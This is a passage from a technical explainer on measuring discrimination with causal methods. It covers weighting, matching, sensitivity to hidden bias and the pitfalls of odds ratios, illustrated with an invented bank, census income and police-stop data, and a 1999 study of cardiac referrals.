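In the reweighted population, half of the men and half of the women apply at each branch, so branch is unrelated to gender. The bank approves 40% of each group (400 of 1,000), so the average causal effect is zero, as before. Dividing 1 instead of the group share by the probability would give the same two rates. Stabilized weights, which use the group share, keep the population at its original size of 2,000 and are usually less extreme when there are many variables.

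To estimate the effect on women, we weight only the men, so that their distribution across branches matches the women's. Each man's weight is the odds of being a woman at his branch, e/(1 − e), which is 0.25 at branch 1 and 4 at branch 2. The 800 men at branch 1 count as 200, with 100 approvals, and the 200 men at branch 2 count as 800, with 240 approvals. The men's weighted approval rate is 34%, compared with 28% for the women.

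Qureshi and colleagues apply these odds weights to small neighborhoods of similar people. In their example, a woman with a low income has 15 nearest neighbors in the data. Four of the seven women and three of the eight men have low incomes, so the unweighted difference is 4/7 − 3/8, or about 20 points. Suppose that the five men with high incomes have a propensity score of 0.8, meaning that their other attributes resemble women's, while the three with low incomes have a score of 0.5. Each of the five then gets a weight of 4 and each of the three a weight of 1. The men's weighted rate of low income falls to 3/23, and the difference rises to 44 points.

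Real data have too many combinations of characteristics to calculate the share of women in each one, so a model has to estimate the propensity score. Khademi and colleagues use all the recorded variables for this. Qureshi and colleagues use logistic regression but advise against including too many variables, because the model can then return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. They recommend selecting variables related to both the group and the outcome with the help of someone who knows the field, and they remove any variable that nearly duplicates group membership.

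Khademi and colleagues then fit a regression to the weighted data. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \delta + \beta A + \theta^\top X$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds and β is their estimate of FACE. At the bank, β is zero. Otherwise its exponential is an odds ratio, a different quantity from a gap in percentage points. The regression gives a second chance to adjust for X. According to Khademi and colleagues, the estimate is right if either the model for the weights or the model for the outcome is right.

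### Matching women with men

Matching pairs each woman i with the man j who is closest to her by some measure of distance and uses his outcome as her Y(0). *Selection on Observables*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this as an attempt to approximate the conditions of a randomized experiment before estimating anything. At the bank, we would match each woman with a man at her own branch. Branch 2 has 800 women and 200 men, so each man there would stand in for four women, which is the same as giving him a weight of 4.

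The most obvious method, exact matching, accepts only a man with the same value on every variable. Khademi and colleagues tried it and got no matches. They report four others:

- **Nearest neighbor** matching looks for the man with the closest propensity score. They compare scores as log odds, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The gap between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 is 2.3 on this scale, while the gap between 0.50 and 0.509 is 0.04. A man can serve as the match for several women.
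- **Nearest neighbor with a caliper** does the same but refuses any match more than a quarter of a standard deviation away.
- **Mahalanobis matching within a caliper** first collects all the men inside that limit, then picks the one whose characteristics are closest.
- **Full matching** sorts people into sets that each contain at least one woman and at least one man, so one set may have a single woman and a dozen men. The men in a set share the weight of its women.

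The Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(i,j) = \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^\top S^{-1} (x_i - x_j)}$$

where S is the covariance matrix of the variables. Dividing by it puts years and dollars on a common scale and avoids counting two closely related variables twice. The extra step is useful because two people can have the same propensity score for different reasons, one because of their occupation and the other because of their hours. Matching on the score makes the groups alike on average, but it does not make each pair alike.

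Before matching, Khademi and colleagues drop everyone whose score falls outside the range that the two groups share. Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, divide continuous variables into bands and then match people exactly on the bands. This method also normally discards people without a match, but they want a discrimination score for every person. They therefore add the variables one at a time in random order, keep each person's last successful match, and average over 100 orders. As a result, someone who is hard to match is compared on only a few variables, or in the worst case with the whole of the other group, which gives the raw gap.

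A researcher can check a match without looking at any outcomes. Khademi and colleagues divided the difference between the groups' average scores by a standard deviation and aimed for a result close to zero. It was 1.16 in the New York police data and 3.35 in the income data before matching, and full matching reduced both to less than 0.001. The researchers also compared the distribution of each variable in the two groups, but published plots for only three variables, all from their synthetic data. They then ran the same regression as before on the matched data and took the coefficient of A as their estimate of FACT.

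### A test with no noise

Khademi and colleagues first applied the methods to simulated data in which they knew the true effect. They drew five variables for each of 1,000 people, made membership of the protected group more likely when the sum of the variables was high, and set the outcome to a weighted sum of the same five variables. Group membership plays no part in the outcome, so the true effect is zero. There is still a raw gap in outcomes between the groups, because people with high values tend both to be in the protected group and to have high outcomes.

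The estimate of FACE was −0.0000000000000001 and those of FACT were as small, which makes them rounding errors. The outcome contains no random noise, so a regression that includes the five variables fits it perfectly, even if the weights or matches are wrong. Two of the four matching methods gave statistically significant effects (p = 0.002 and p = 0.026), which Khademi and colleagues rightly ignored because the effects were so small. They say the data let them vary the amount of discrimination, but they report only the case with none. That case can show only whether the methods find discrimination where there is none, and it barely tests that because the regression fits perfectly.

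Other researchers have run more demanding tests by altering real data. Qureshi and colleagues took the Adult data and gave low incomes to 80% of the divorced people with high incomes, regardless of gender. A good measure should not count this as gender discrimination, although it affects women more if more of them are divorced. Their weighted measure showed less discrimination against people resembling women than before the change, while the unweighted measure barely changed. Pappadà and Pauli instead added discrimination by switching the outcomes of up to 10% of non-white people from high income to low and of up to 10% of white people from low to high. Their scores moved in the right direction, and moved further when they switched more outcomes.

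### Income and arrests

Khademi and colleagues removed records with missing values from the Adult data, which left 46,033 people. The outcome is an income above $50,000 a year, and A = 1 for women. From the police data, they kept 7,593 stops in 2014 of men recorded as Black-Hispanic or White. The outcome is an arrest, and A = 1 for Black-Hispanic men. The table gives their coefficients, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

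| | Adult: effect of being a woman on high income | New York: effect of being Black-Hispanic on arrest |
|---|---|---|
| FACE, by weighting | −1.069 (−1.78 to −0.36) | 0.273 (0.03 to 0.52) |
| FACT, nearest neighbor | −0.637 (−0.89 to −0.39) | 0.049 (−0.32 to 0.41) |
| FACT, nearest neighbor with caliper | −0.650 (−0.87 to −0.43) | 0.246 (−0.07 to 0.56) |
| FACT, Mahalanobis within caliper | −0.586 (−0.84 to −0.33) | 0.324 (−0.04 to 0.68) |
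| FACT, full matching | −0.573 (−0.80 to −0.35) | 0.155 (−0.18 to 0.49) |

Negative numbers in the Adult column mean that women are less likely to have a high income than similar men. All five are clearly different from zero. The FACE coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.34 and the full-matching coefficient to 0.56.

Khademi and colleagues say that the Adult result agrees with earlier work, including Nabi and Shpitser's. Nabi and Shpitser estimated that a woman's odds of a high income would be more than three times higher if she were a man and had the marital status she would have had as a man. The Adult odds ratio of 0.34 also implies a factor of about three. But Nabi and Shpitser included the effect of gender through marital status, whereas Khademi and colleagues seem to have adjusted for marital status, so the two figures measure different effects.

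The estimate depends heavily on which variables are assumed to come between gender and income. *IncomeSCM* (2024), which builds a simulator from the Adult data, draws a diagram in which age, sex, race and native country have no causes, and education, occupation, marital status and working hours all come later. Nabi and Shpitser drew a similar diagram, except that marital status influences education instead of the reverse. More recently, Mahajan fitted a model to the Adult data in *CausalFairnessInAction*, and it predicted a high income for women 20.3 percentage points less often than for men. Mahajan attributes 3.9 points to education and occupation and 16.5 to a direct effect. Because education and occupation are the only mediators in this analysis, any effect that operates through working hours or marriage counts as direct.

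It is also unclear whose decision the Adult outcome represents, because FACE is a property of a decision rule and no single employer set these incomes. The outcome may not measure individual income either. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, quote the documentation of a related census data set, which implies that the Adult outcome comes from adjusted gross income, a line on the American tax return. Married couples who file jointly report one such figure for both spouses. If the census used it, a wife with a modest salary and a well-paid husband would appear to have a high income. That would fit the results of Qureshi and colleagues, who found that divorced, widowed, separated or single women faced a disadvantage of about 20 points compared with similar men, while married women living with their husbands had a slight advantage.

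In New York, FACE was significant (p = 0.030) but none of the FACT estimates were. Khademi and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the two measures average over different people, as they do at the two-branch bank. For that to explain the New York result, being Black-Hispanic would have to raise the chance of arrest more for the White men police stopped than for the Black-Hispanic men they stopped. That could happen if the White men had mostly done something more serious, but Khademi and colleagues offer no evidence for it.

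A simpler explanation is chance. All four FACT estimates are positive, one is larger than the FACE estimate, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. The FACT estimates are also less precise, with standard errors from 0.160 to 0.186, against 0.126 for FACE. Three of the four methods reuse some White men and ignore most of the others, so they use only 1,264 to 1,414 White men as comparisons for 2,605 Black-Hispanic men. With a standard error of 0.160, the coefficient of 0.246 would have needed to reach 0.31 to be significant. The four FACT estimates also differ from one another by more than the FACE estimate differs from their average. The data are compatible with a modest effect that is the same for everybody, and equally with no effect on the Black-Hispanic men.

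Khademi and colleagues also note that Kusner and colleagues had found discrimination against individuals in the same police records. They attribute the apparent conflict to the difference between group and individual fairness, but the FACT estimate is too imprecise to rule out an odds ratio of 1.6, so it does not contradict the earlier finding.

### Husbands and wives

The difference of 3.35 standard deviations between men's and women's scores in the Adult data is very large. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, the curves would share only about 9% of their area. Education, occupation and working hours would not normally separate men from women so sharply.

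The likely cause is a column named "relationship", which describes a person's place in the household. The data's official page at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) lists the column's values as wife, own-child, husband, not-in-family, other-relative and unmarried. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* shows that almost all people with the value "husband" are male and almost all with the value "wife" are female.

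Khademi and colleagues do not list their 45 features, but this column seems to have been among them. Le Quy and colleagues count 2,809 people with no recorded occupation, and removing them from the 48,842 leaves 46,033. One yes-or-no feature for each value of employment type (7), marital status (7), occupation (14), relationship (6) and race (5), plus the six numerical columns, makes exactly 45.

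If so, the overlap assumption fails for a large part of the data. A husband's probability of being a woman is close to zero and a wife's is close to one. The few exceptions, which may be clerical errors, have a large influence on the estimate. About a third of the people in the data are women, so a woman recorded as a husband whose propensity score is 0.001 gets a stabilized weight of about 330. Matching has the same problem, because any wife who is matched on this variable has to share one of a handful of men with other wives.

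The published results show signs of this. The FACE estimate uses all 46,033 people and has a standard error of 0.361. Full matching uses only 28,650 people, but its standard error is 0.115. A few people with very large weights would produce this pattern. Full matching also dropped 17,383 people. The whole data set has 16,192 women, so at least 29,841 of the 46,033 people were men. Full matching kept 15,320 men, so about half of the men had no counterpart among the women.

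Discarding people in this way is better than extrapolating for them, but it changes the population that the estimate describes. The FACT estimates apply to the 13,330 women within the shared range, which probably excludes some wives. The FACE estimate covers everyone, including the husbands, and the regression has to extrapolate because the data provide almost no evidence about them. The gap between −1.069 and about −0.6 may therefore be due more to poor overlap than to any difference between the effect on everyone and the effect on women.

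The column has another problem besides overlap. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* points out that "husband" and "wife" are gendered terms, so a person would have had the other label if their sex had been different. It makes no sense to hold "husband" fixed while changing a man into a woman. Including the column in X therefore violates Mossé and colleagues' condition that X must not include characteristics that make up the attribute itself.

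Qureshi and colleagues discarded the relationship column as a proxy for sex, and Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, removed it because gender and marital status together already contain the information. Marital status can stay, since both men and women are married. However, screening by a single measure of association can miss such columns. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between relationship and sex it is only 0.271, on a scale where 1 would mean a near-perfect proxy, because it averages over all six relationship values, several of which reveal little about sex. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) therefore tests each value separately, and flags "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female.

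The New York data don't have this problem. Full matching kept 7,563 of the 7,593 men there.

### How much hidden bias an estimate can survive

Matching can make people alike only in the recorded variables. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a method for calculating how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to overturn a result. If the recorded variables capture everything, each person in a matched pair of a woman and a man was equally likely to be the woman. Rosenbaum lets an unrecorded trait multiply the odds by up to a factor Γ (gamma), so the chance for either person lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). With Γ = 2, the chance is between one third and two thirds.

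Suppose a bank made different decisions about the man and the woman in 100 matched pairs, and refused the woman in 65 of them. Pairs with the same decision don't affect the test. With Γ = 1, this is like getting at least 65 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of about 0.002. With Γ = 1.25, the worst case is a coin that lands heads 56% of the time, and the probability rises to about 0.04. With Γ = 1.5, the worst case is 60% heads and the probability is 0.18. The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ is about 1.3.

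Khademi and colleagues tried values of Γ from 1 to 10. On the Adult data, they report that three of the four matching estimates remained significant at every value and that the full-matching estimate remained significant up to 4.5. On the New York data, two estimates were robust at every value, while the nearest-neighbor estimate with a caliper was robust up to 8.5 and the full-matching estimate up to 3. They conclude that their findings are fairly robust to hidden confounding.

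These thresholds are hard to believe. In the example, the ratio of pairs is 65 to 35, or 1.86. A hidden trait with Γ = 1.86 that also decided who got refused would produce this ratio without any discrimination, so the result can't stay significant at a larger Γ. The same limit applies to any matched comparison of yes-or-no outcomes. The Adult coefficients correspond to odds ratios between 0.52 and 0.56, or 1.8 to 1.9 when inverted. Unless the matched pairs showed a much larger disparity than the regressions did, significance should have disappeared before Γ reached 2. Khademi and colleagues name the software they used but not which of its tests they ran.

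For New York, it is unclear what "robust" means. The procedure looks for the Γ at which the largest possible p-value rises above 0.05, but none of the four estimates was significant at Γ = 1, and the largest possible p-value can only increase from there. The results therefore stay insignificant however much hidden bias is allowed. A more useful question is how much hidden bias could have concealed a real effect, and very little would have been enough. The coefficient of 0.246 would be significant after correcting for an unrecorded difference that lowered the Black-Hispanic men's odds of arrest by about 7%.

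Γ also has a less natural meaning for gender than for a drug. A doctor may give a drug to patients who look ill in unrecorded ways, and Γ measures how strongly this affects who gets it. Gender isn't assigned this way, so when X includes education and occupation, Γ instead describes how much women and men with the same X differ in other respects, such as years out of work. Some of these differences may be effects of gender.

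### Doubly robust estimates and bounds

Statisticians now often combine the weights and the outcome model in one formula. To estimate the approval rate if everyone were a woman, let m₁(x) be a model's prediction for a woman with characteristics x, and compute

$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[ m_1(X_i) + \frac{A_i\,(Y_i - m_1(X_i))}{e(X_i)} \right]$$

The first term predicts everyone's outcome, and the second corrects those predictions by weighting their errors for actual women. The same formula with 1 − A and 1 − e gives the rate if everyone were a man, and the difference between the two rates is the average causal effect.

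This estimate is "doubly robust" because it needs only one of the two models to be right. If a researcher ignores the branches at the two-branch bank and predicts 28% for every woman, the corrections average (0.60 − 0.28)/0.2 = 1.6 for the 200 women at branch 1 and (0.20 − 0.28)/0.8 = −0.1 for the 800 women at branch 2. They total 240, or 12 percentage points over 2,000 applicants, which raises the estimate to the correct 40%. If the researcher instead wrongly sets every score to 0.5 but predicts 60% and 20% at the two branches, the corrections average zero and the estimate is again 40%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 28%, the women's raw approval rate.

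Khademi and colleagues use the same term for their regressions, but for yes-or-no outcomes they report the regression's coefficient, while this formula gives the difference in rates that defines FACE. The formula also works with models more flexible than logistic regression. In the lecture notes *Boosted propensity score estimation*, Ridgeway (2025) explains how to estimate the scores by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Ridgeway's first examples of effects to estimate include the effect of race on an arrest or a sentence.

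These refinements don't help if a confounder is missing from X. One can then calculate a range for the effect instead of a single number. Schröder and colleagues do this with models that limit how strongly an unrecorded variable can be related to the attribute, again by a factor Γ. In the simplest such model, learning the unrecorded variable changes the odds that a given applicant is a woman by at most a factor of Γ, up or down.

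For the effect on women at the two-branch bank, the weights of approved and refused men could therefore each be wrong by a factor of up to Γ. We estimated that the bank would have approved 34% of the women had they been men. For small values of Γ, this rate could be as low as 34% divided by Γ.

| Γ | Women's approval rate had they been men | Effect on women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | −6 points |
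| 1.2 | 28.3% to 40.5% | −12.5 to −0.3 points |
| 1.5 | 22.7% to 49.3% | −21.3 to +5.3 points |

The evidence of discrimination against women still holds if a hidden variable changes the odds by a fifth, but not if it changes them by half. The range includes zero once Γ reaches 34/28, or about 1.21. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

Schröder and colleagues derive such ranges separately for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They allow a hidden variable to link the attribute with the outcome, a mediator or an observed confounder, and they train prediction models to keep the worst case small. Someone still has to choose Γ, and Schröder and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field or heuristics based on the data. At the bank, a lawyer for the women would have to argue that nothing missing from the files separates men and women at the same branch by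 as much as a fifth in the odds.

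## What an odds ratio says about discrimination

FACE and FACT are differences between probabilities, but for yes-or-no outcomes Khademi and colleagues estimate them with logistic regression, which works with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). In *Odds Ratios*, Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski give the example of a group of patients of whom 30% die, so the odds of dying are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If 5% die, the odds are 0.053, close to the probability. The gap widens as the probability rises. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 90% means odds of 9.

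An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. If a bank refuses half of its female applicants and a tenth of its male applicants, the odds of refusal are 1 for women and 1/9 for men. The odds ratio is 9, although a woman's chance of refusal is only five times a man's. If the bank refused both groups at the same rate, the odds ratio would be 1.

### From a coefficient to an odds ratio

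Logistic regression adds up the contributions of gender, education, working hours and so on to the log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log odds can take any value from minus infinity to infinity, so no sum of contributions ever produces a probability below 0 or above 1. The coefficient of A is the difference in log odds between a woman and a man with the same X. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing the numbers behind them, so the odds ratio is e raised to the power of the coefficient:

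$$\text{odds ratio} = e^{\beta}, \qquad e^{-1.069} \approx 0.34$$

Khademi and colleagues present their results correctly, reporting that a woman's odds of a high income are 0.34 times a man's and that a Black-Hispanic man's odds of arrest are 1.31 times a White man's. They are less careful in their methods section, where they describe the weighting coefficient as corresponding to "the causal odds ratio" and the matching coefficient as being that ratio, without mentioning that the coefficients must first be exponentiated.

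A coefficient of 0 means no effect, as does an odds ratio of 1. Someone who mistook the New York coefficient of 0.273 for an odds ratio would conclude that police were far less likely to arrest Black-Hispanic men than White men, which is the opposite of the finding. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with −1.069, because an odds ratio can't be negative.

### From an odds ratio to percentage points

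When women's odds of a high income are about a third of men's, their probability of one is more than a third of men's, and how much more depends on the men's probability. Suppose 30% of men with a certain education, job and working week have a high income. Their odds are 0.43, so the odds for similar women are 0.43 × 0.34 ≈ 0.15. That is a probability of 13%, or about 43% of the men's. If 60% of the men have high incomes, the women's probability is 34%, more than half of the men's.

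The general formula needs the odds ratio OR and the baseline p₀, the rate in the comparison group:

$$p_1 = \frac{OR \times p_0}{1 - p_0 + OR \times p_0}$$

The next table applies it to an odds ratio of 1.87, the size of one published estimate for race and COMPAS scores.

| Rate in the comparison group | Rate in the protected group | Gap | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.9 points | 1.85 |
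| 10% | 17% | 7 points | 1.72 |
| 50% | 65% | 15 points | 1.30 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points | 1.05 |

Reading the odds ratio as a ratio of chances does little harm when the outcome is rare. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) puts the limit at about 10%. Above that, the odds ratio can substantially overstate the ratio of chances. Refused loans, high incomes and high risk scores are often more common than that.

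Even without a baseline, an odds ratio sets a ceiling on the gap. The gap is widest when the two rates lie equally far on either side of 50%, where it equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{OR} - 1}{\sqrt{OR} + 1}$$

(For ratios below 1, the formula gives the gap with a minus sign.) Applied to the estimates of Khademi and colleagues, and assuming that the odds ratio is the same for everyone, it gives these ceilings:

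| Estimate | Coefficient | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, FACE | −1.069 | 0.34 (0.17 to 0.70) | 26 points |
| Income, FACT by full matching | −0.573 | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.71) | 14 points |
| Arrest, FACE | 0.273 | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.68) | 7 points |
| Arrest, FACT by full matching | 0.155 | 1.17 (0.84 to 1.63) | 4 points |

The New York estimate of FACE therefore implies that being Black-Hispanic raised the chance of arrest after a stop by at most 7 percentage points on average, and by less if police arrest few of the people they stop. With a baseline of 15%, the increase is 4 percentage points.

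### "40% less likely"

*The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin et al., 1999), an experiment published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, showed how badly an odds ratio can mislead the public. The researchers recruited 720 doctors at two medical conferences and told them only that the study concerned clinical decisions. Each doctor watched a recorded interview with a patient who complained of chest pain, read the test results and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, in which a specialist passes a thin tube into the heart to look for blocked arteries.

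The patients were eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns, read the same scripts and made the same hand movements. Schulman and colleagues also varied the type of pain, the patient's risk factors and the result of a stress test. They assigned each doctor one of the resulting 144 cases at random.

The doctors referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the Black patients. The odds of referral were 9.6 for white patients and 5.5 for Black patients, and the paper's abstract reported an odds ratio of 0.60. Men and women were also referred at rates of 90.6% and 84.7%, and the odds ratio for women was the same. According to Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care*, journalists widely took this to mean that doctors were "40% less likely" to refer Black people and women. Headlines included "Heart Care Reflects Race and Sex, Not Symptoms".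 A Black patient's chance of referral was in fact about 7% lower than a white patient's, a difference of 6 percentage points.

The trade article *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999) took the odds ratio of 0.4 for Black women and reported that they received 40% of the referrals that white men received. The correct figure was 87%.

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a critique in the same journal that July, showing that the doctors had referred white men, Black men and white women at the same rate, 90.6%, and Black women at 78.8%. The average effect of being Black on referral was therefore −6 points, the average of zero for men and −12 points for women. Because the main analysis reported race and sex separately, it counted the low rate for Black women twice, once as an effect of race and once as an effect of sex. Schulman and colleagues also reported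 a separate odds ratio for Black women in their abstract, but the headlines used the simpler figures for race and sex.

Woloshin added that most of the remaining gap came from a single actress, the older Black woman. Only one actor represented each combination of race, sex and age, so nobody can separate the effect of race from that of the actress's manner. Schulman and colleagues had tried to allow for this by asking the doctors to rate each patient's personality, and adjusting for the ratings did not change their main results.

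The critics also questioned whether a lower referral rate meant worse care. Catheterization carries risks, and they found it implausible that almost 90% of these patients needed it.

By then the study had led to White House meetings and talk of congressional hearings, according to California Healthline's *Minority Health*. Schulman and colleagues conceded that odds ratios had probably caused confusion. The journal's editors accepted responsibility for the media's interpretation. "We should not have allowed the use of odds ratios in the abstract," they wrote, adding that the study had overstated its evidence of racism and sexism.

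The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists replied that Black women were treated differently however anyone reported it. The data support this, but percentages can also mislead in the other direction. The doctors declined to refer 21.2% of the Black women and 9.4% of everyone else, a gap of about 12 points. One can accurately describe this same gap by saying that Black women were 13% less likely to get a referral, or that they were more than twice as likely to be denied one.

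Misreadings of this kind are common in medicine. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynecology, 26% of which interpreted odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, and a review of obesity research that found the same mistake in 23%. In an example from *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, people who received a subsidy for malaria tests were 1.45 times as likely to get tested, but the odds ratio was 2.7.

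### The odds ratio changes when the groups are combined

Anyone who knows the baseline can correct a misreading like the one in 1999, but odds ratios have another problem that remains even when readers understand them correctly.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and half of each group have strong files and half have weak ones. Gender is unrelated to the strength of the file, so there is no confounding and the file is not a mediator. The bank treats women much worse than men, whether their files are strong or weak.

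| | Men refused | Women refused | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
| Weak files | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9 |
| All applicants | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The average causal effect of being a woman is 40 points, which is the gap among strong files, among weak files and overall. The odds ratio is 9 in each group but 5.4 when the two are combined, although only the grouping has changed. Statisticians call the 9 a conditional odds ratio, because it compares people with the same recorded variables, and the 5.4 a marginal odds ratio, because it compares the population's overall rates. A measure that can change in this way when groups are combined is called "noncollapsible".

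This happens because log odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 10% to 50% adds 2.2 to the log odds, and so does going from 50% to 90%. The combined rates of 30% and 70% lie closer to the middle, where a 40-point increase adds only 1.7.

The overall odds ratio may not be a weighted average of the group odds ratios, whatever weights we choose. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2017) gives an example of a randomized trial with an odds ratio of 3 for men, 3 for women and 2.82 for everyone, but any weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3. The overall figure can also fall well outside the range of the group figures. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) constructs a population in which a drug has an odds ratio of about 0.17 for men and for women but 0.26 for both together.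 A ratio of probabilities doesn't have this problem. At the bank, it is 5 for strong files, 1.8 for weak files and 2.33 overall, which is the average of 5 and 1.8 weighted by the number of men the bank refused in each group.

Kenah (2023), in *Rothman diagrams*, explains the difference geometrically. For this example, the diagram is a square with the men's refusal rate on the horizontal axis and the women's on the vertical axis. Strong files are the point (10, 50) and weak files are (50, 90). Any mixture of the two lies on the straight line between them, and an even mixture is at (30, 70). The points with a gap of 40 also form a straight line, so every mixture has a gap of 40. The points with an odds ratio of 9 form a curve that bends away from the diagonal on which men and women have equal rates. The mixtures therefore lie between the curve and the diagonal, where odds ratios are closer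 to 1. Kenah shows that a measure is collapsible only if, for every value it can take, the points with that value form a straight line.

The regressions of Khademi and colleagues include X, so their coefficients are conditional on X. In the invented bank, a regression on gender and file strength gives a coefficient of 2.2 (an odds ratio of 9), and a regression on gender alone gives 1.7 (5.4). Every applicant's propensity score is 0.5 and every weight is 1, so weighting changes nothing. The weights are correct in both regressions, but the two coefficients differ, and neither is the average causal effect, which is 0.40. Khademi and colleagues claim that correct weights are enough. This is true for continuous outcomes such as a salary in dollars, where the coefficient is a difference between averages.

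The size of the discrepancy depends on how strongly X predicts the outcome. Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, give an approximation for a single variable X with coefficient θ:

$$\ln(\text{marginal OR}) \approx \frac{\ln(\text{conditional OR})}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,\theta^2\,\text{var}(X)}}$$

For the bank it gives 6.3, which roughly approximates the true 5.4. Kenah adds that the discrepancy is large only when the conditional odds ratio is far from 1 and the groups have very different rates. In Kenah's data on smoking and death, 15% of the younger women and 86% of the older women died within 20 years. The estimated conditional odds ratio is 1.54, and the marginal odds ratio could be as low as 1.23 in a population split about evenly by age. The discrepancy is probably smaller for the New York odds ratio of 1.31 than for the income figure of 0.34.

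### What the coefficient can still test

On Kenah's diagram, the diagonal represents no effect, whether the effect is measured as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio. Because the diagonal is straight, if the odds ratio is 1 for each kind of file, it is 1 overall. Noncollapsibility moves the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it.

If weighting or matching has balanced the groups, the coefficient is also a sound test of whether the average effect is zero. Men and women then have the same mix of X, so a model without gender predicts the same average refusal rate for both. Adding gender changes the fit only if their weighted rates differ. The coefficient is therefore zero exactly when the weighted gap is zero, and otherwise has the same sign as the gap. This holds even when opposite effects cancel, as at the two-branch bank, or when the model is wrong about how X affects refusals.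 Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, cites a similar result for randomized trials, where common regression tests with suitable standard errors keep the correct rate of false alarms in large samples even when the model is wrong.

Schomaker also warns that conditional and marginal odds ratios can point in opposite directions. Kenah's argument implies that noncollapsibility alone can't cause this reversal. It has to come from confounding or from effects that differ between groups, and balance prevents it in the weighted data.

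So the finding that women in the census data were less likely to have high incomes than similar men depends on the assumptions about X and on whether X is balanced between the women and men compared, not on how anyone interprets −1.069. Balance is doubtful in these data because few women resemble the husbands.

The size of the coefficient is much less useful, especially for comparisons. In *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* (2018), Norton and Dowd argue that an effect has no single odds ratio, because each estimate depends on the sample and on the variables in the model. They trace this to the part of the decision that the model can't explain. Suppose a bank scores every applicant, deducts 10 points from women and lends to everyone above a cut-off. A researcher who sees only the decisions can't measure the deduction in points, so the regression measures it relative to the spread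 in scores that the recorded variables don't explain. If the researcher adds variables that are unrelated to gender and halve this spread, the coefficient roughly doubles, even though the bank still deducts 10 points.

Noncollapsibility undermines a common check for confounding, which is to add a variable and see whether the estimate changes. At the bank with strong and weak files, adding file strength raises the odds ratio from 5.4 to 9, though file strength is neither a confounder nor a mediator. A lawyer for the women could therefore make the bank look worse by adding controls unrelated to gender. An odds ratio could also stay the same after adjustment because noncollapsibility offsets real confounding.

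Comparisons between countries or companies have the same problem. Karlson and Jann compare 10,068 Americans with 2,185 Danes to see how much having a college-educated parent raises a person's chance of getting a college degree, after adjusting for academic ability.

| Effect of a parent's degree, adjusted for ability | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional odds ratio | 3.4 | 2.9 |
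| Marginal odds ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average difference in probability | 17 points | 20 points |

Parental education seems to matter more in the United States by the first measure, equally in both countries by the second and more in Denmark by the third. None of these differences between the countries is statistically significant, but the ranking would depend on the measure even if they were.

The same caution applies to the comparison of FACE with FACT. Khademi and colleagues use a regression with a single coefficient for gender, which assumes that the conditional odds ratio is the same for everyone. If that is true, it doesn't matter whose records count for more, and weighting and matching should give the same coefficient apart from chance. Weighting gave −1.069 and matching gave about −0.6. Either chance explains the difference or the model is wrong for some of the people, and the difference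 doesn't measure how far FACE is from FACT in either case.

FACE and FACT can also differ when a regression gives the same odds ratio for everyone. Suppose the conditional odds ratio is 1.87 and there are two kinds of people, one that would face a 10% refusal rate as men and one that would face a 50% rate. Being a woman raises the rate by 7 percentage points for the first kind and 15 for the second. If 800 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women are of the first kind, FACE is 11 points, the average over everyone, and FACT is nearly 14 points, the average over the women.

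### Predicting everyone's outcome twice

The remedy is simple and uses the same regression. Karlson and Jann describe it in four steps:

1. Fit a model of the outcome that includes the attribute and X.
2. Use the model to predict each person's probability of the outcome twice, once with the attribute set to 1 and once with it set to 0, leaving X as it is.
3. Average each set of predictions.
4. Compare the two averages, by subtracting them or by calculating an odds ratio from them.

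Subtracting gives an estimate of the quantity that defines FACE:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\hat p(1, X_i) - \hat p(0, X_i)\big]$$

Here p̂(1, Xᵢ) is the predicted probability for person i as a woman, and p̂(0, Xᵢ) is the prediction for the same person as a man. Averaging over the women alone gives FACT. At the bank with strong and weak files, the model predicts 50% as a woman and 10% as a man for each applicant with a strong file, and 90% and 50% for each applicant with a weak one. The averages are 70% and 30%, so the effect is 40 percentage points. The marginal odds ratio, computed from these averages, is 5.4.

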